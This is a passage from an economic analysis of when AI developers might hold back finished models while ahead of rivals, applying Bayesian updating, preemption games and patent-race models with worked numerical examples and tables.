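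Kaplan proposes that developers track several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and the speed-up of AI research, and says that Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. If rivals did the same, the leader could measure their hidden progress instead of guessing at it. An outside evaluator with access to several companies could also provide that measurement. Until then, the leader has to infer rivals' progress from what they say and don't say.

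### What a rival's silence is worth

Suppose the leader has just finished a powerful model and thinks there is a 50% chance that its main rival has a comparable one. A month passes and the rival announces nothing. Before relaxing, the leader should ask how likely this silence would be if the rival had such a model, and how likely it would be if the rival didn't.

A rival without a comparable model would almost certainly have kept quiet, say with a probability of 95%, leaving 5% for bluffs and false rumours. A rival with one might also have kept quiet, say with a probability of 80%, because it was still testing the model, using it for research or holding it back for safety. Of 1,000 leaders in this position, 500 would have a rival with a comparable model, and 400 of those rivals would be silent. The other 500 would have a rival without one, and 475 of those rivals would be silent. So of the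 875 leaders who hear nothing, 400, or 46%, have a rival with a comparable model. Silence therefore lowers the leader's estimate by only four percentage points, from 50% to 46%.

Further silence lowers the leader's estimate slowly. If each month counted as fresh evidence of the same strength, the leader would need 13 silent months to get its estimate below 10%, and the rival could easily build the model in that time. An announcement or a rumour is much stronger evidence. In the first group, 100 leaders hear one, compared with 25 in the second, so hearing one raises the estimate from 50% to 80%. A leader can therefore quickly get good evidence that a rival is close, but rarely that it is far behind.

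How much a developer can learn from a rival's silence depends on how readily rivals release their models. If developers released every model as soon as they could, a rival with a comparable model might have only a 20% chance of staying quiet, and a silent month would cut the estimated chance that it has one from 50% to 17%. The 80% in the example assumes that companies often keep finished models internal. Conditional withholding therefore partly undermines itself, because the more developers practise it, the less any of them can tell whether it is ahead.

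### Two ways to misjudge a lead

If a leader holds back its best model without realizing that a rival has caught up, it loses sales or competitive position for little benefit. The rival may release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, so the public gets less protection than the leader thinks it is providing. The leader can still use the delay for safety work on its own model.

The leader can also wrongly believe that a rival is close. It then rushes to release a model, or to train the next one, before finishing the safety work, even though it would have lost little by waiting. As a result, the world faces the danger months before any competitor would have created it.

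Let *a* be the loss from the first mistake, *b* the loss from the second, and *q* the probability that a rival has caught up. The expected loss is *qa* from waiting and (1 − *q*)*b* from going ahead. The leader should wait if *qa* is smaller, that is, if *q* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). At 50% it should wait if *b* is larger than *a*, and at 46% if *b* is more than 84% of *a*. The rival's silent month therefore changes the decision only for a company that considers the two mistakes almost equally bad.

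By the same formula, if the "clear evidence" that Anthropic requires before it must delay means being 90% sure, the company acts as though waiting by mistake were nine times as harmful as rushing by mistake. One could defend that ratio for a development delay that might let a careless rival take the lead, but it's hard to defend for holding back a release for a few weeks.

The decision also depends on whether the company counts harm to others. Suppose it would lose 10 by waiting mistakenly and 4 by rushing mistakenly. It should then release whenever *q* is above 29%, so at 46% it releases. If rushing mistakenly would also do 20 worth of harm to everyone else, and the company counted that harm as its own, it should wait at any *q* up to 71%. These numbers are invented, but a real company that ignored harm to others would also release at a lower *q*, because it bears most of the loss from waiting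 too long, while outsiders bear much of the harm from a dangerous release.

Experience is unlikely to correct this bias, because a company that rushed by mistake may never learn that it had months to spare, while one that waited by mistake finds out on the day its rival releases a matching model.

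## Working out what going first is worth

How much a company loses by waiting depends on how much it would gain by releasing first. Economists study that gain with preemption games, in which waiting makes an action more valuable but whoever acts first does better than whoever acts second. One of the oldest is a duel in which two people, each with one shot, walk towards each other. Their aim improves as they get closer, but a duellist who waits for a certain hit gives the other time to fire first.

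Fear of coming second can destroy the whole benefit of waiting. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) gives the example of the centipede game, in which two players take turns either adding money to the other's account or taking what is in their own and ending the game. Two patient players could both get rich. But whoever has the last turn will take the money, so the other player does better to stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so the first player ends the game immediately.

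### Two firms and a new technology

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied two firms that can each switch to a cheaper way of making their product. A firm that switches early earns extra profit at its rival's expense, but the cost of switching falls over time. In this version of the game, each firm picks its date at the start and cannot change it.

Suppose each firm earns 10 a month with the old technology. If only one firm has the new technology, it earns 18 and its rival earns 7. Once both have it, they earn 11 each. Installation costs 412 at the start, the cost halves every year, and both firms discount future profits at 2% a month. These figures are invented, but they fit the assumptions listed in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002), a survey of this research. A firm with the new technology earns more than it did when neither firm had it, even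 if its rival has it too, and the first firm to install it gains more (8 a month, from 10 to 18) than the second (4 a month, from 7 to 11).

The first firm should wait as long as another month's delay saves it more than the 8 it would earn that month from the technology. It adopts in month 24, when the cost has fallen to 103 and a month's delay saves about 6 through the falling price and 2 in interest. The second firm would gain only 4 a month, so it waits until month 36. The two firms are identical, but they adopt a year apart and the first does better.

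Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) lets the firms change their plans. If one firm plans to move in month 24, the other can move in month 23 and take the better position. The first firm then prefers month 22, and so on. The date keeps getting earlier until going first is worth no more than going second, which in this example happens in month 7. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization, because the race uses up the extra profit (the "rent") from being first.

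| What the firms can do | First installation | Second installation | Value to the first firm | Value to the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix their dates in advance | Month 24 | Month 36 | 513 | 479 |
| Move at any time | Month 7 | Month 36 | 443 | 443 |
| Keep the old technology forever | Never | Never | 500 | 500 |

The values are each firm's discounted profits, minus the cost of installation. In the race, both firms do worse than if nobody had invented the technology. The first firm pays 269 for an installation that would have cost 103 if it had waited until month 24, and the second spends more than two years at a disadvantage.

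The firms could also agree to wait until month 60 and install the technology together, when the price is very low. Each would then get 511. In this example the agreement fails, because a firm that breaks it and moves alone in month 24 gets 513. But if having the technology alone brought in 17 a month instead of 18, a firm could get at most 508 by breaking the agreement, so neither would. Fudenberg and Tirole proved that, in general, late joint adoption is an equilibrium if the gain from moving first is small enough. The race is also still an equilibrium, so which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

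For an AI developer, the falling cost could be that of releasing a model before it is safe, including emergency fixes, lawsuits and lost trust, which falls as safety work progresses. Moving the release from month 24 to month 7 then means releasing the model with much of that work unfinished, only because the other company might do the same a little later.

### How quickly the rival must answer

In Reinganum's game, both firms end up better off with the new technology, so they only have to decide when to install it. Two developers with a dangerous model, however, may be better off if neither ever releases it, because once both sell it, competition may push prices down while each pays more to run the model and deal with misuse.

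Suppose each developer earns 10 a month while both hold back their strongest models. If one releases its model, it earns 16 a month until the other does the same, and then each earns 9. The first to release gains 6 a month until its rival responds, then loses 1 a month forever. At a discount rate of 2% a month, a loss of 1 a month forever is worth 50 if it starts today, and less if it starts later. If the rival takes 7.7 months to respond, the extra profit and the later loss are both worth about 43 today, so the company breaks even. If the rival would respond sooner, the company should keep holding its model back.

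To get the general condition, let *h* be the monthly profit when both hold, *s* the profit of a sole releaser, *m* each company's profit once the rival has matched the release, *r* the discount rate and *T* the response lag, the time between one developer's release and its rival's matching release. Going first adds *s* − *h* a month until *T* and costs *h* − *m* a month afterwards, so it pays if

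(*s* − *h*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>) > (*h* − *m*)*e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>

which is the same as

*T* > (1/*r*) ln[(*s* − *m*)/(*s* − *h*)]

With the numbers above, this is ln(7/6)/0.02, or 7.7 months. It applies only if *h* is larger than *m*. If both companies earn more once both have released, going first pays however fast the rival is.

The threshold depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. A discount rate of 2% a month is already high, about 27% a year. At 5% a month, which might fit a company that urgently needs money, the threshold falls to 3.1 months, and at 1% it rises to 15.4 months. If a sole releaser earned 25 a month instead of 16, the threshold would be 3.2 months.

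The response lag also determines which of the two games from the start of this report the developers are playing. The next table assumes that a developer whose rival has released alone earns 6 a month until it responds. Each value is a developer's total discounted profit from the choice in that column.

| Response lag | Both hold | Release first | Release second | Both release at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
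| 1 month | 500 | 457 | 447 | 450 |
| 4 months | 500 | 477 | 438 | 450 |
| 12 months | 500 | 525 | 418 | 450 |

With a lag of 12 months, a developer should release its model no matter what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With a lag of one or four months, it should do what it expects its rival to do, as in the assurance game. The shorter the lag, the less it needs to trust its rival. At four months, it should hold if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold. At one month, a chance of about 6% is enough, because it loses so little by coming second.

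### A finished model on the shelf

For each developer, the value of going first depends on how long the other would take to respond. A follower deciding whether to release first therefore has to estimate how quickly the leader could respond, which depends on what the leader has held back.

Suppose the company in the January example has finished its model but not released it, and a follower builds an equally good one by July. The leader needs perhaps a month to set up the servers and safety filters for a launch. The follower would get 457 by releasing first and 500 by holding, so it should hold too. Now suppose the leader has postponed training instead, and needs another year to build a comparable model when the follower finishes. The follower gets 525 by releasing, so it releases. A leader can therefore discourage a follower from going first by holding back a finished model, but delaying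 development gives the follower a reason to go first.

This argument assumes that the leader is willing to release. A company that held its model back because it was dangerous may not want to sell it a month after a rival's launch. If the company insists on finishing a year of safety work, its response lag is up to a year, even if the model is already built. An exit condition shortens the lag. Under Anthropic's lead clause, a follower's release would be good evidence that Anthropic had lost its lead, which would free it to respond quickly. The conditional promise therefore gives followers less reason to go first than an unconditional one would, but the deterrent is the possible release of a model that may still be unsafe.

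The follower must also believe that the shelved model exists. Suppose it thinks the leader either has a finished model and can respond in a month, or has none and needs a year. By going first, the follower loses 43 in the first case and gains 25 in the second. It should hold back only if it thinks the chance of a finished model is above 36%. A leader can raise that estimate by announcing the model, but this also shows rivals that such a model can be built.

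The longer the follower would take to respond, the more the leader gains by releasing first, and that response time is roughly the length of the lead. With the six-month lead in the example, releasing first is worth 490, so the company should hold. With a nine-month lead, it is worth 508, so the company should release. A promise that applies only when the lead is long therefore applies when breaking it is most profitable. If the follower keeps working, the lead shrinks and the temptation to release fades. A nine-month lead falls below 7.7 months after about six weeks, and holding then becomes the better choice even for a company that cares only about profit.

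### When not selling pays

This assumes that the leader and the follower earn the same while both hold. A leader often earns more because it already sells the most popular model. If it released a new model, that model would take customers from the old one. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compared the value of an invention to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who can license it to a competitive industry. If the old technology earns the monopolist 20 a month and the new one would earn 30, the monopolist gains 10. An inventor with no existing sales who could earn the same 30 would gain all of it. Economists now call the monopolist's smaller gain from inventing the replacement effect.

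The same effect raises the threshold in the response-lag formula. Suppose the leader earns 14 a month from its current model, would earn 16 as the sole seller of the new one, and would earn 13 after a rival matched it. Releasing the new model gains it only 2 a month until the rival catches up, and the release pays only if that takes more than 20 months. A dominant company therefore loses less money by keeping its promise than an equally advanced company with few customers would.

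Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains why the replacement effect is weaker for new products than for cheaper ways of making existing ones. A monopolist can sell the old product alongside the new one and charge different customers different prices. An AI developer can do this too, by keeping its old model as a budget option, so that the new model replaces fewer of the old one's sales.

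Arrow's monopolist has no competitor that could invent the same thing. If a newcomer could, the incumbent has a reason to invent it first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed this in 1982 with a model in which an incumbent and a newcomer compete for a patent, and whoever spends more wins it. Suppose the incumbent earns 20 a month alone. If the newcomer wins, competition cuts the incumbent's profit to 7, and the newcomer earns 9. The incumbent will pay up to 13 a month to win, the difference between 20 and 7, while the newcomer will pay at most 9. The incumbent outbids the newcomer because two competing companies together earn less (16) than one monopolist (20).

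An incumbent may hold a patent only to protect its existing business, without ever using it. Norbäck, Persson and colleagues (2020) call these "sleeping patents". A powerful model that a company builds but doesn't sell looks a little like one, and a sceptic might suspect the same motive.

But a sleeping patent works because the law forbids others from using the invention, and nothing forbids a rival from training a similar model. Gilbert notes that the 1982 result requires nearly perfect protection from competition, no other way into the market, and near certainty that the highest spender wins. It also requires that the newcomer can't strike a deal. Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if companies can sell patents to each other, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, and preemptive patenting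 disappears.

Keeping a model unreleased can still protect a leader's business if it discourages a follower from launching its own. It can do this because it lets the leader respond quickly to a launch. This works only against a follower that has something to lose.

### Several rivals, loyal customers and the next release

A newcomer with almost no revenue has little to lose. Suppose it earns 1 a month now, would earn 8 as the sole seller of a powerful model, and would earn 5 after the leader answered. It should release even if the leader can answer the same day, because 5 is more than 1. The number of rivals therefore matters, because one such company can end a hold that all the others would have respected. Fudenberg and Tirole found that rent equalization can fail with more than two firms. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, showed that even many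 identical firms adopt a technology one after another if it is worth less to each firm the more others have it.

Extra rivals can also make the leader more willing to wait. The leader is the only seller until the fastest follower releases a competing model, so a second or third capable follower can shorten that period and reduce the reward for going first. The leader may then have a good reason to hold back its model while some of the followers do not.

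Going first is also worth more if the first company keeps some advantage after its rival catches up. The example assumes it keeps none. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) includes a case in which the first firm keeps a larger share of the market the longer it has been alone there. If the first developer kept enough customers to earn 9.5 a month instead of 9, the threshold would fall from 7.7 months to 4. If it earned 10, the rival could not answer fast enough to deter it. When customers switch easily, the first company gains them faster while it is alone but keeps fewer of them after the rival answers. Easy switching could therefore make going first more or less attractive, depending on how long the rival takes to answer.

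The example's weakest assumption is that each company releases once and lives with the result forever. AI developers replace their models several times a year. Suppose a new generation of models makes the current one obsolete after 12 months, and both companies then go back to earning 10, whatever they did before. The first to release now loses 1 a month only until the 12 months are up. The threshold falls from 7.7 months to about a month and a half, and many leads are longer than that. A company that expects its rival to remember a broken truce should be more careful, since it may lose the next year's profits too.

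A leader may also space out its releases for purely commercial reasons. *On the Competitive Pressure Created by the Diffusion of Innovations* (Mookherjee and Ray, 1991) models a dominant firm with a series of possible innovations, each of which gradually spreads to competitors after the firm adopts it. When firms compete on price, the dominant firm does best to leave gaps between adoptions. From outside, such a gap could look just like restraint for safety.

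Nobody knows in advance how profitable a powerful model will be either. Customers may not need it, or a government may ban it after the first accident. The company that goes first finds out at its own expense, and its rivals learn from watching. In a model that Hoppe describes, this can make firms prefer to wait. Each firm tries to move first if the chance of success is high, but below a certain chance, the second to move does better. A slightly lower chance of success can even benefit both firms, because it stops them from racing. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* finds that very unpredictable demand can also lead two firms to wait and invest together.

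The evidence from other industries is mixed. Hoppe cites a study of American newspapers in the 1960s, which found that a paper was less likely to buy a new kind of printing press if its only local rival had closed, as one would expect if fear of the rival drove purchases. But she also cites research on 50 markets, which found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average. Neither study covers products that could cause a catastrophe, but the second gives developers reason to doubt that rushing to release first is always worthwhile.

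### When each side's progress is secret

In the games so far, each firm knows what the other has. Hopenhayn and Squintani studied a race between two firms that each see only their own progress. Each firm works on an invention that improves by random amounts at random times, and pays a running cost to continue. At any moment a firm can stop and patent what it has, which ends the race and leaves the other firm with less.

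In the paper's equilibrium, each firm stops once its invention is good enough, and that standard falls over time. Early on, the rival has probably achieved little, so a firm can wait for something better. Later, the rival has had time to make progress and might need only one more improvement to file. Each firm therefore grows more afraid as time passes without a filing, and settles for a weaker invention.

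This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which a rival's silence slightly lowered the estimated chance that it had a comparable model. But that calculation treated the rival's position as fixed. Silence is still evidence that the rival wasn't ready yesterday, but the rival has since had another day to work. Six months of silence should therefore reassure the leader less than the earlier calculation suggests.

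Secrecy still makes the race last longer. If both firms could see each other's progress, each would try to stop just before the other. Hopenhayn and Squintani showed that, under fairly general conditions, the firms would then settle from the start for a lower standard, one they come down to only gradually when progress is secret. Leaks also make firms stop sooner, since a firm that expects its results to get out has more reason to patent a modest invention now. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012), in *Potential competition in preemption games*, similarly found that firms waste less of the profit by racing when they don't know whether a rival exists.

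This is a problem for proposals that developers share measurements of their unreleased models. Shared data would help a leader check that it is ahead, but two closely matched companies could also use it to decide when to rush. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms racing to invest in a risky project and finds that policies promoting disclosure by all firms equally may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

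Fudenberg and Koh's result from the start of this report points the other way, since it shows that a longer delay in seeing a rival's progress makes it more tempting to abandon a shared slow pace. Firms in their game that have slowed down together can respond when they see a rival speed up, whereas nobody can respond in Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race because the first patent ends it. AI developers fall in between, since a rival can answer a release but may need months. If both companies have finished models and can answer within weeks, openness should help them keep holding back, because each can see that it would gain little by going first. If one company would need a year to answer, revealing this would give the other a reason to release.

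## Predicting how hard rivals will work

In the preemption games, companies choose only when to act. The follower in the January example also chooses how much to spend on catching up, which helps determine how long the leader's six-month lead lasts. Economists study this choice using patent races, in which several firms seek the same invention and the first to find it takes the whole prize. AI fits this description only loosely, because a developer that finishes second can still sell its model. But patent races give definite predictions about what a firm does when its rival slows down.

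### A race in which nobody is ahead

In the simplest model of a patent race, each firm chooses an effort *x*, which is the yearly rate at which it succeeds. An effort of 0.7 gives it about even odds of succeeding within a year. The model is memoryless, meaning that a firm that has worked for three years without success is no closer to succeeding than one that has just started. As Doraszelski (2003) explains, a firm's past research therefore doesn't affect how hard it works now.

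In the version by Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, firms pay for research for as long as the race lasts. Let *V* be the prize, *r* the interest rate, *c*(*x*) the yearly cost of effort and *y* the rival's effort. Leaving out any fixed cost of entering, a firm's expected profit is

*Q* = (*xV* − *c*(*x*)) / (*r* + *x* + *y*)

The top line is what the firm expects to win per year, minus what it pays. Dividing by *r* + *x* + *y* turns this into a total, because the race ends at the rate *x* + *y* and the firm discounts the future at *r*. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

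*c*′(*x*) = *V* − *Q*

A firm adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the gain from winning now. That gain is the prize minus the value of still being in the race.

Suppose the prize is 1, the interest rate is 0.1 and effort costs *x*²/2 a year. Then *c*′(*x*) is simply *x*, so *x* = 1 − *Q*. Putting in the formula for *Q* gives

(1 − *x*)(0.1 + *x* + *y*) = *x* − *x*²/2

If both firms race, *y* equals *x* and the equation becomes 1.5*x*² − 0.9*x* − 0.1 = 0, which gives *x* = 0.696. If the rival stops, *y* is zero and the equation becomes 0.5*x*² + 0.1*x* − 0.1 = 0, which gives *x* = 0.358. So when one firm visibly stops, the other cuts its effort from about 0.70 to 0.36, and its chance of succeeding within a year drops from 50% to 30%.

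The firm slows down without a rival because it loses less by waiting. Staying in the race is then worth 0.64 instead of 0.30, so winning today would gain it 0.36 instead of 0.70.

This favors conditional withholding, but the effect shrinks quickly if the leader only slows down. A leader that halves its effort to 0.35 lowers the follower's best reply only to 0.60. Withholding a release may even raise the follower's effort. If the leader uses its unreleased model to work on the next one at one and a half times its old rate, the follower's best reply rises to 0.75.

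Lower effort also doesn't reduce the follower's total spending. The follower expects to spend 0.17 in all when both firms race and 0.18 when it is alone, because it then spends less per year but for almost four times as long.

If both firms slowed to an effort of 0.27, each would expect a payoff of 0.36 instead of 0.30. But if one firm works at 0.27, the other does best by working at 0.57, so each has a reason to break an agreement to slow down, as with joint waiting in the prisoner's dilemma.

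Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had assumed that firms pay the whole cost of research at the start, so a firm's expected profit is *xV*/(*r* + *x* + *y*) − *c*(*x*). With the same numbers, the two models produce different results when there are more than two firms.

| Firms racing | Effort per firm, paying as they go (Lee and Wilde) | Effort per firm, paying up front (Loury) |
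|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

If a leader stops and leaves one follower, that follower slows down in both the pay-as-you-go model and the up-front model. If it leaves two followers, they slow down in the pay-as-you-go model, but each works slightly harder in the up-front model because it has a better chance of recovering its money. Total effort in the up-front model still falls from 1.39 to 1.00, so the first success comes later on average.

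AI developers commit money to data centres well ahead, but pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, put both kinds of cost into one model and found that an extra competitor could either raise or lower firms' effort. The timing of a hold's announcement also matters, because a follower that has already committed its money can't respond until it sets its next budget.

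### When it matters who is ahead

Vickers objected that memoryless models "are not really models of races at all", because no firm in them can be ahead of another. This is a serious defect when the models are used to judge a promise that depends on a lead.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and the prize is large enough to make research profitable for one firm but not for two. In the paper's first example, the firm that starts slightly earlier keeps going and the other quits at once, however small the head start. If both continued, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in was profitable even against a rival. From then on it would never quit, and the follower would face a loss. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits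 rather than spend more on research.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in experience. The follower might do this by getting lucky at an early stage of research or by making progress before the leader notices. In another example, each firm takes zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's progress one period late. Taking two steps at once costs more than taking them one at a time. A follower may still try to catch up if it is one step behind, but it gives up if it is two or more behind.

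Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1, and sprinting, which means taking two steps at once, costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower sprints and the leader takes a single step, they finish together and each has an even chance of the prize. If both sprint, the leader wins. Neither can settle on a predictable choice, so in equilibrium the follower gives up 60% of the time and sprints 40%, and the leader sprints 40% of the time to guard against this.

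Halving the delay before firms see each other's progress also halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes. Secrecy about progress therefore keeps firms that are far behind in the race. A leader that publishes measurements of its unreleased models might discourage distant followers, even if a close follower responded to the same data by rushing.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. They also found that who wins depends on patience, efficiency and how much each player values the prize, as well as on distance from the finish. A follower that values the prize enough can make a firm closer to the finish give up. An AI developer with a very rich backer might be such a follower.

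The market for AI models supports several sellers, so a developer a few months behind is unlikely to quit. Race models with more uncertainty predict milder reactions. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. In his earlier thesis, Vickers computed an example with a prize of 1, no discounting and several stages of research. When each firm has one stage left, both exert an effort of 0.67. If the leader has one stage left and the follower has two, the leader's effort falls to 0.38 and the follower's to 0.25. If the follower has three, their efforts are 0.17 and 0.07.

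Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage version of Lee and Wilde's race and reached similar conclusions. The leader always works harder than the follower, and both speed up if the follower draws level. In theory, a follower that falls behind might slow down because it has less to gain from catching up, or speed up to match a leader that has sped up. In simulations over a wide range of costs, prizes and interest rates, the follower never sped up after falling behind. Grossman and Shapiro did construct an exception, in which firms can choose only between two speeds and don't discount the future. Each firm would rather go slowly throughout if the other did, but both speed up after the first success because each expects the other to.

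They also found that competition intensifies when a leader shares its early results. Leaks that bring a follower level with the leader should have the same effect. The follower doesn't have to make the discovery itself, but it then works harder than before.

### What a conditional pause does

The two-stage race can show how a promise to pause only while ahead differs from a promise to stop for good. The prize of 1, the interest rate of 0.1 and the costs stay the same, but a firm needs two successes to win instead of one. Before either firm succeeds, both work at 0.35. After one completes the first stage, the leader works at 0.47 and the other firm at 0.25. If the other firm catches up, both work at 0.70, as in the one-stage race.

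Now suppose the leader pauses with one stage left. The follower needs to know what drawing level would be worth. If the leader will then resume, it is worth only 0.30, the value of a level race between two firms. If the leader has stopped for good, it is worth 0.64, because the follower can finish alone. Solving the earlier equation for a general prize *V* gives the follower's best effort:

*x* = √(*R*² + 2*RV*) − *R*, where *R* = *r* + *y*

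| Leader's plan | Follower's effort while behind | Follower's effort once level | Average time until somebody finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.6 years |
| Pause until the follower draws level | 0.17 | 0.70 | 6.7 years |
| Pause for good | 0.27 | 0.36 | 6.5 years |

While the follower is behind, the conditional pause slows it more than the permanent one does, because catching up would only start an expensive race. Once it draws level, though, its effort quadruples. The exit condition therefore ends the leader's restraint just when both firms have the most reason to rush.

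Pausing lowers the leader's expected profit from 0.53 to 0.19 and its chance of winning from 83% to 50%. The long delays also depend on there being only one follower, because a second would give the first a reason to hurry throughout the pause. And the follower must believe that the leader has stopped. If it suspects that the leader is still working, it has no reason to slow down.

### What followers learn from the leader's success

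The models so far assume that each firm knows how hard the problem is. AI developers often don't know whether current methods can produce a given ability, and a rival's success is evidence that they can. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) studies a race in which firms are unsure of their chances of success. When a rival completes an early stage, a firm is discouraged because it is less likely to win, but it is also encouraged because it learns that the project may be easier than it feared.

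Suppose a follower can spend 30 for a chance at a prize of 100. If current methods can reach the goal, the follower has a 60% chance of winning while it is level with the leader and a 40% chance once the leader is ahead. If they can't, it has no chance. A follower that gives current methods a 50% chance of working expects to win 30, which only covers its costs. After the leader succeeds, the follower knows the methods work and expects to win 40, so it should invest. A follower that was already 90% confident expected to win 54, and the leader's success lowers this to 40. In this example, the leader's success encourages any follower whose confidence was below two-thirds.

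How rivals respond therefore depends partly on the kind of model the leader has. Few rivals doubt that somebody can build a slightly better version of last year's model, so they mainly learn from news of one that they are behind. But learning that a model has an ability they thought was years away can convince them and their investors to spend more. This encouragement should fade when a second company announces the same ability, because by then everyone knows it is possible.

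A secret success has the opposite effect. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) found in *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* that firms become more pessimistic as time passes without a success, cut their research and may leave the race. Suppose a follower initially sees a 50% chance that the goal is reachable and, if it is, a 40% chance for each of two firms to reach it within a year. After a year in which neither appears to have succeeded, the follower's estimate that the goal is reachable drops to 26%, even if the leader has secretly reached it.

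Choi suggests that his model might help explain why companies shelve innovations. But a follower that knows companies do this shouldn't assume that a silent leader has failed. If the follower counts only its own year without success, its estimate drops to 38% instead of 26%. So secretly holding back an innovation discourages rivals less once they expect it.

### When a leader gains by announcing

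A leader may want to reveal its progress even if this helps its rivals. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2008) shows that a leader sometimes discloses early results to signal its commitment to the project, which may make a rival quit. If finishing the project costs little, the leader can get the same effect without disclosing anything. In an earlier working paper, Gill found that where competition between the final products is weak, the leader discloses promising results but may keep very good ones secret. It also becomes more secretive as disclosure reveals more to rivals.

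The two-stage race gives a rough idea of when a leader benefits from an announcement. A leader with one stage left has an expected payoff of 0.53 against a follower with two left, 0.64 if the follower quits, and 0.30 if the follower draws level. An announcement therefore gains it 0.11 if the follower quits, and loses it 0.23 if it gives away enough for the follower to draw level. The leader should announce only if the first outcome is more than twice as likely as the second. For an AI company facing well-funded rivals, that condition seems hard to meet.

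*Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) models a two-stage race in which firms are unsure both about each other and about whether the project can work. In the model, a firm announces a first-stage success if it comes early enough in the race, and otherwise hides it.

Other reasons to disclose depend on patent law. A patent requires an advance over what the public already knows, so a firm that publishes its results makes the next patent harder to get. Baker and Mezzetti (2005) show in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* that this can prolong the race. According to Baker and Lichtman, a laggard may publish to stop the leader from getting a patent if the laggard has little chance of overtaking it. A leader may publish to make the race less rewarding for its rival, hoping the rival quits. An AI developer doesn't need a patent to release a model, so making patents harder to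 get would do little to slow its rivals.

In Gill's terms, an announced hold sends a mixed signal. A leader normally discourages followers by showing that it will finish, but a leader that announces a hold also tells them that it has stopped. The exit condition partly offsets this, because it signals that the leader will resume if followers get close. A company that wanted its hold to discourage rivals should therefore stress how quickly it could restart, although this would make the hold look less like a safety measure.

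### How the predictions have fared

Experiments give these theories only partial support. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, had participants race to complete ten steps first. At each step they invested points, and investing more gave them a better chance of moving forward. Tied participants invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but this may reflect a general tendency to invest more after making progress. The size of the gap between participants mostly did not affect investment in the way the theory predicts. Leaders invested no more than followers, unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly.

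Field evidence gives more support to the idea that closeness matters. Lynch (2004), in *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments*, found that jockeys in Arabian horse races rode faster in the second half when their nearest competitor was closer, and when they would lose more prize money by dropping a place. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because a jockey can see the gap, and a horse race pays several prizes and has a fixed finish.

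A 2011 change in American patent law provides evidence closer to research. It gave priority to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent, which made patenting more of a race. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2022) found that financially constrained firms, which tend to be slow to file, then increased their scientific publishing relative to other firms, apparently to block competitors' patents and prolong the race. After the change, firms also filed fewer patents in technologies where they lagged and were more likely to abandon those technologies. That fits the discouragement effect, although a firm that files fewer patents may still be doing as much research.

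In the hard disk drive industry between 1987 and 1999, laggards were more likely to imitate a leader that had disclosed its core technology. But those leaders then launched their next generation sooner, and the laggards were slow to launch theirs. Copying the current product may have distracted the laggards from building the next one. The same could happen to AI followers if they put their effort into matching a released model.

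None of these tests involves a leader that stops voluntarily, so the predictions about holds rest on theory. Given Zizzo's results, I would not count on a well-funded follower slowing down just because it is behind. I expect such a follower's effort to depend more on doubts about feasibility and hopes of catching up than on the threat of losing everything.

### How each model moves a follower's effort

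The table compares each case with one in which the follower believes the leader is still working and hasn't finished. In an announced hold, the leader says it is ahead and has stopped development. In a secret hold, it stops without telling anyone. In models with several stages, a release counts as the leader completing a stage.

| Model | Announced hold | Secret hold | Release | Main assumption |
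|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Wilde | Down | No change | Down to zero, until the next race starts | Firms pay as they go, and the first takes everything |
| Loury | Down with one follower, up with two | No change | No change, because followers have already paid | Firms pay up front, and hear of the hold before they do |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Down to zero if the follower can't overtake, but it stays in if the hold lets it draw level | No change while the follower thinks it is close | Down to zero if the follower is too far behind | The prize repays only one firm's research |
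| Grossman and Shapiro; Harris and Vickers | Down while behind, then sharply up once level | No change until the follower learns that it has caught up | Usually down, but up if the release helps the follower draw level | Research has stages, and firms can see the gap |
| Choi; Malueg and Tsutsui | Up if the follower doubted that the goal was reachable, otherwise down | Down, as the follower loses confidence | Same as for an announced hold, with stronger proof | Nobody knows at the start how hard the goal is |
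| Gill | Down if the follower expects the leader to resume and finish | No change, or down if finishing is cheap | Not covered, since the model concerns unfinished research | Disclosure signals commitment, and followers may quit |

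## Adding the risk of disaster to the race

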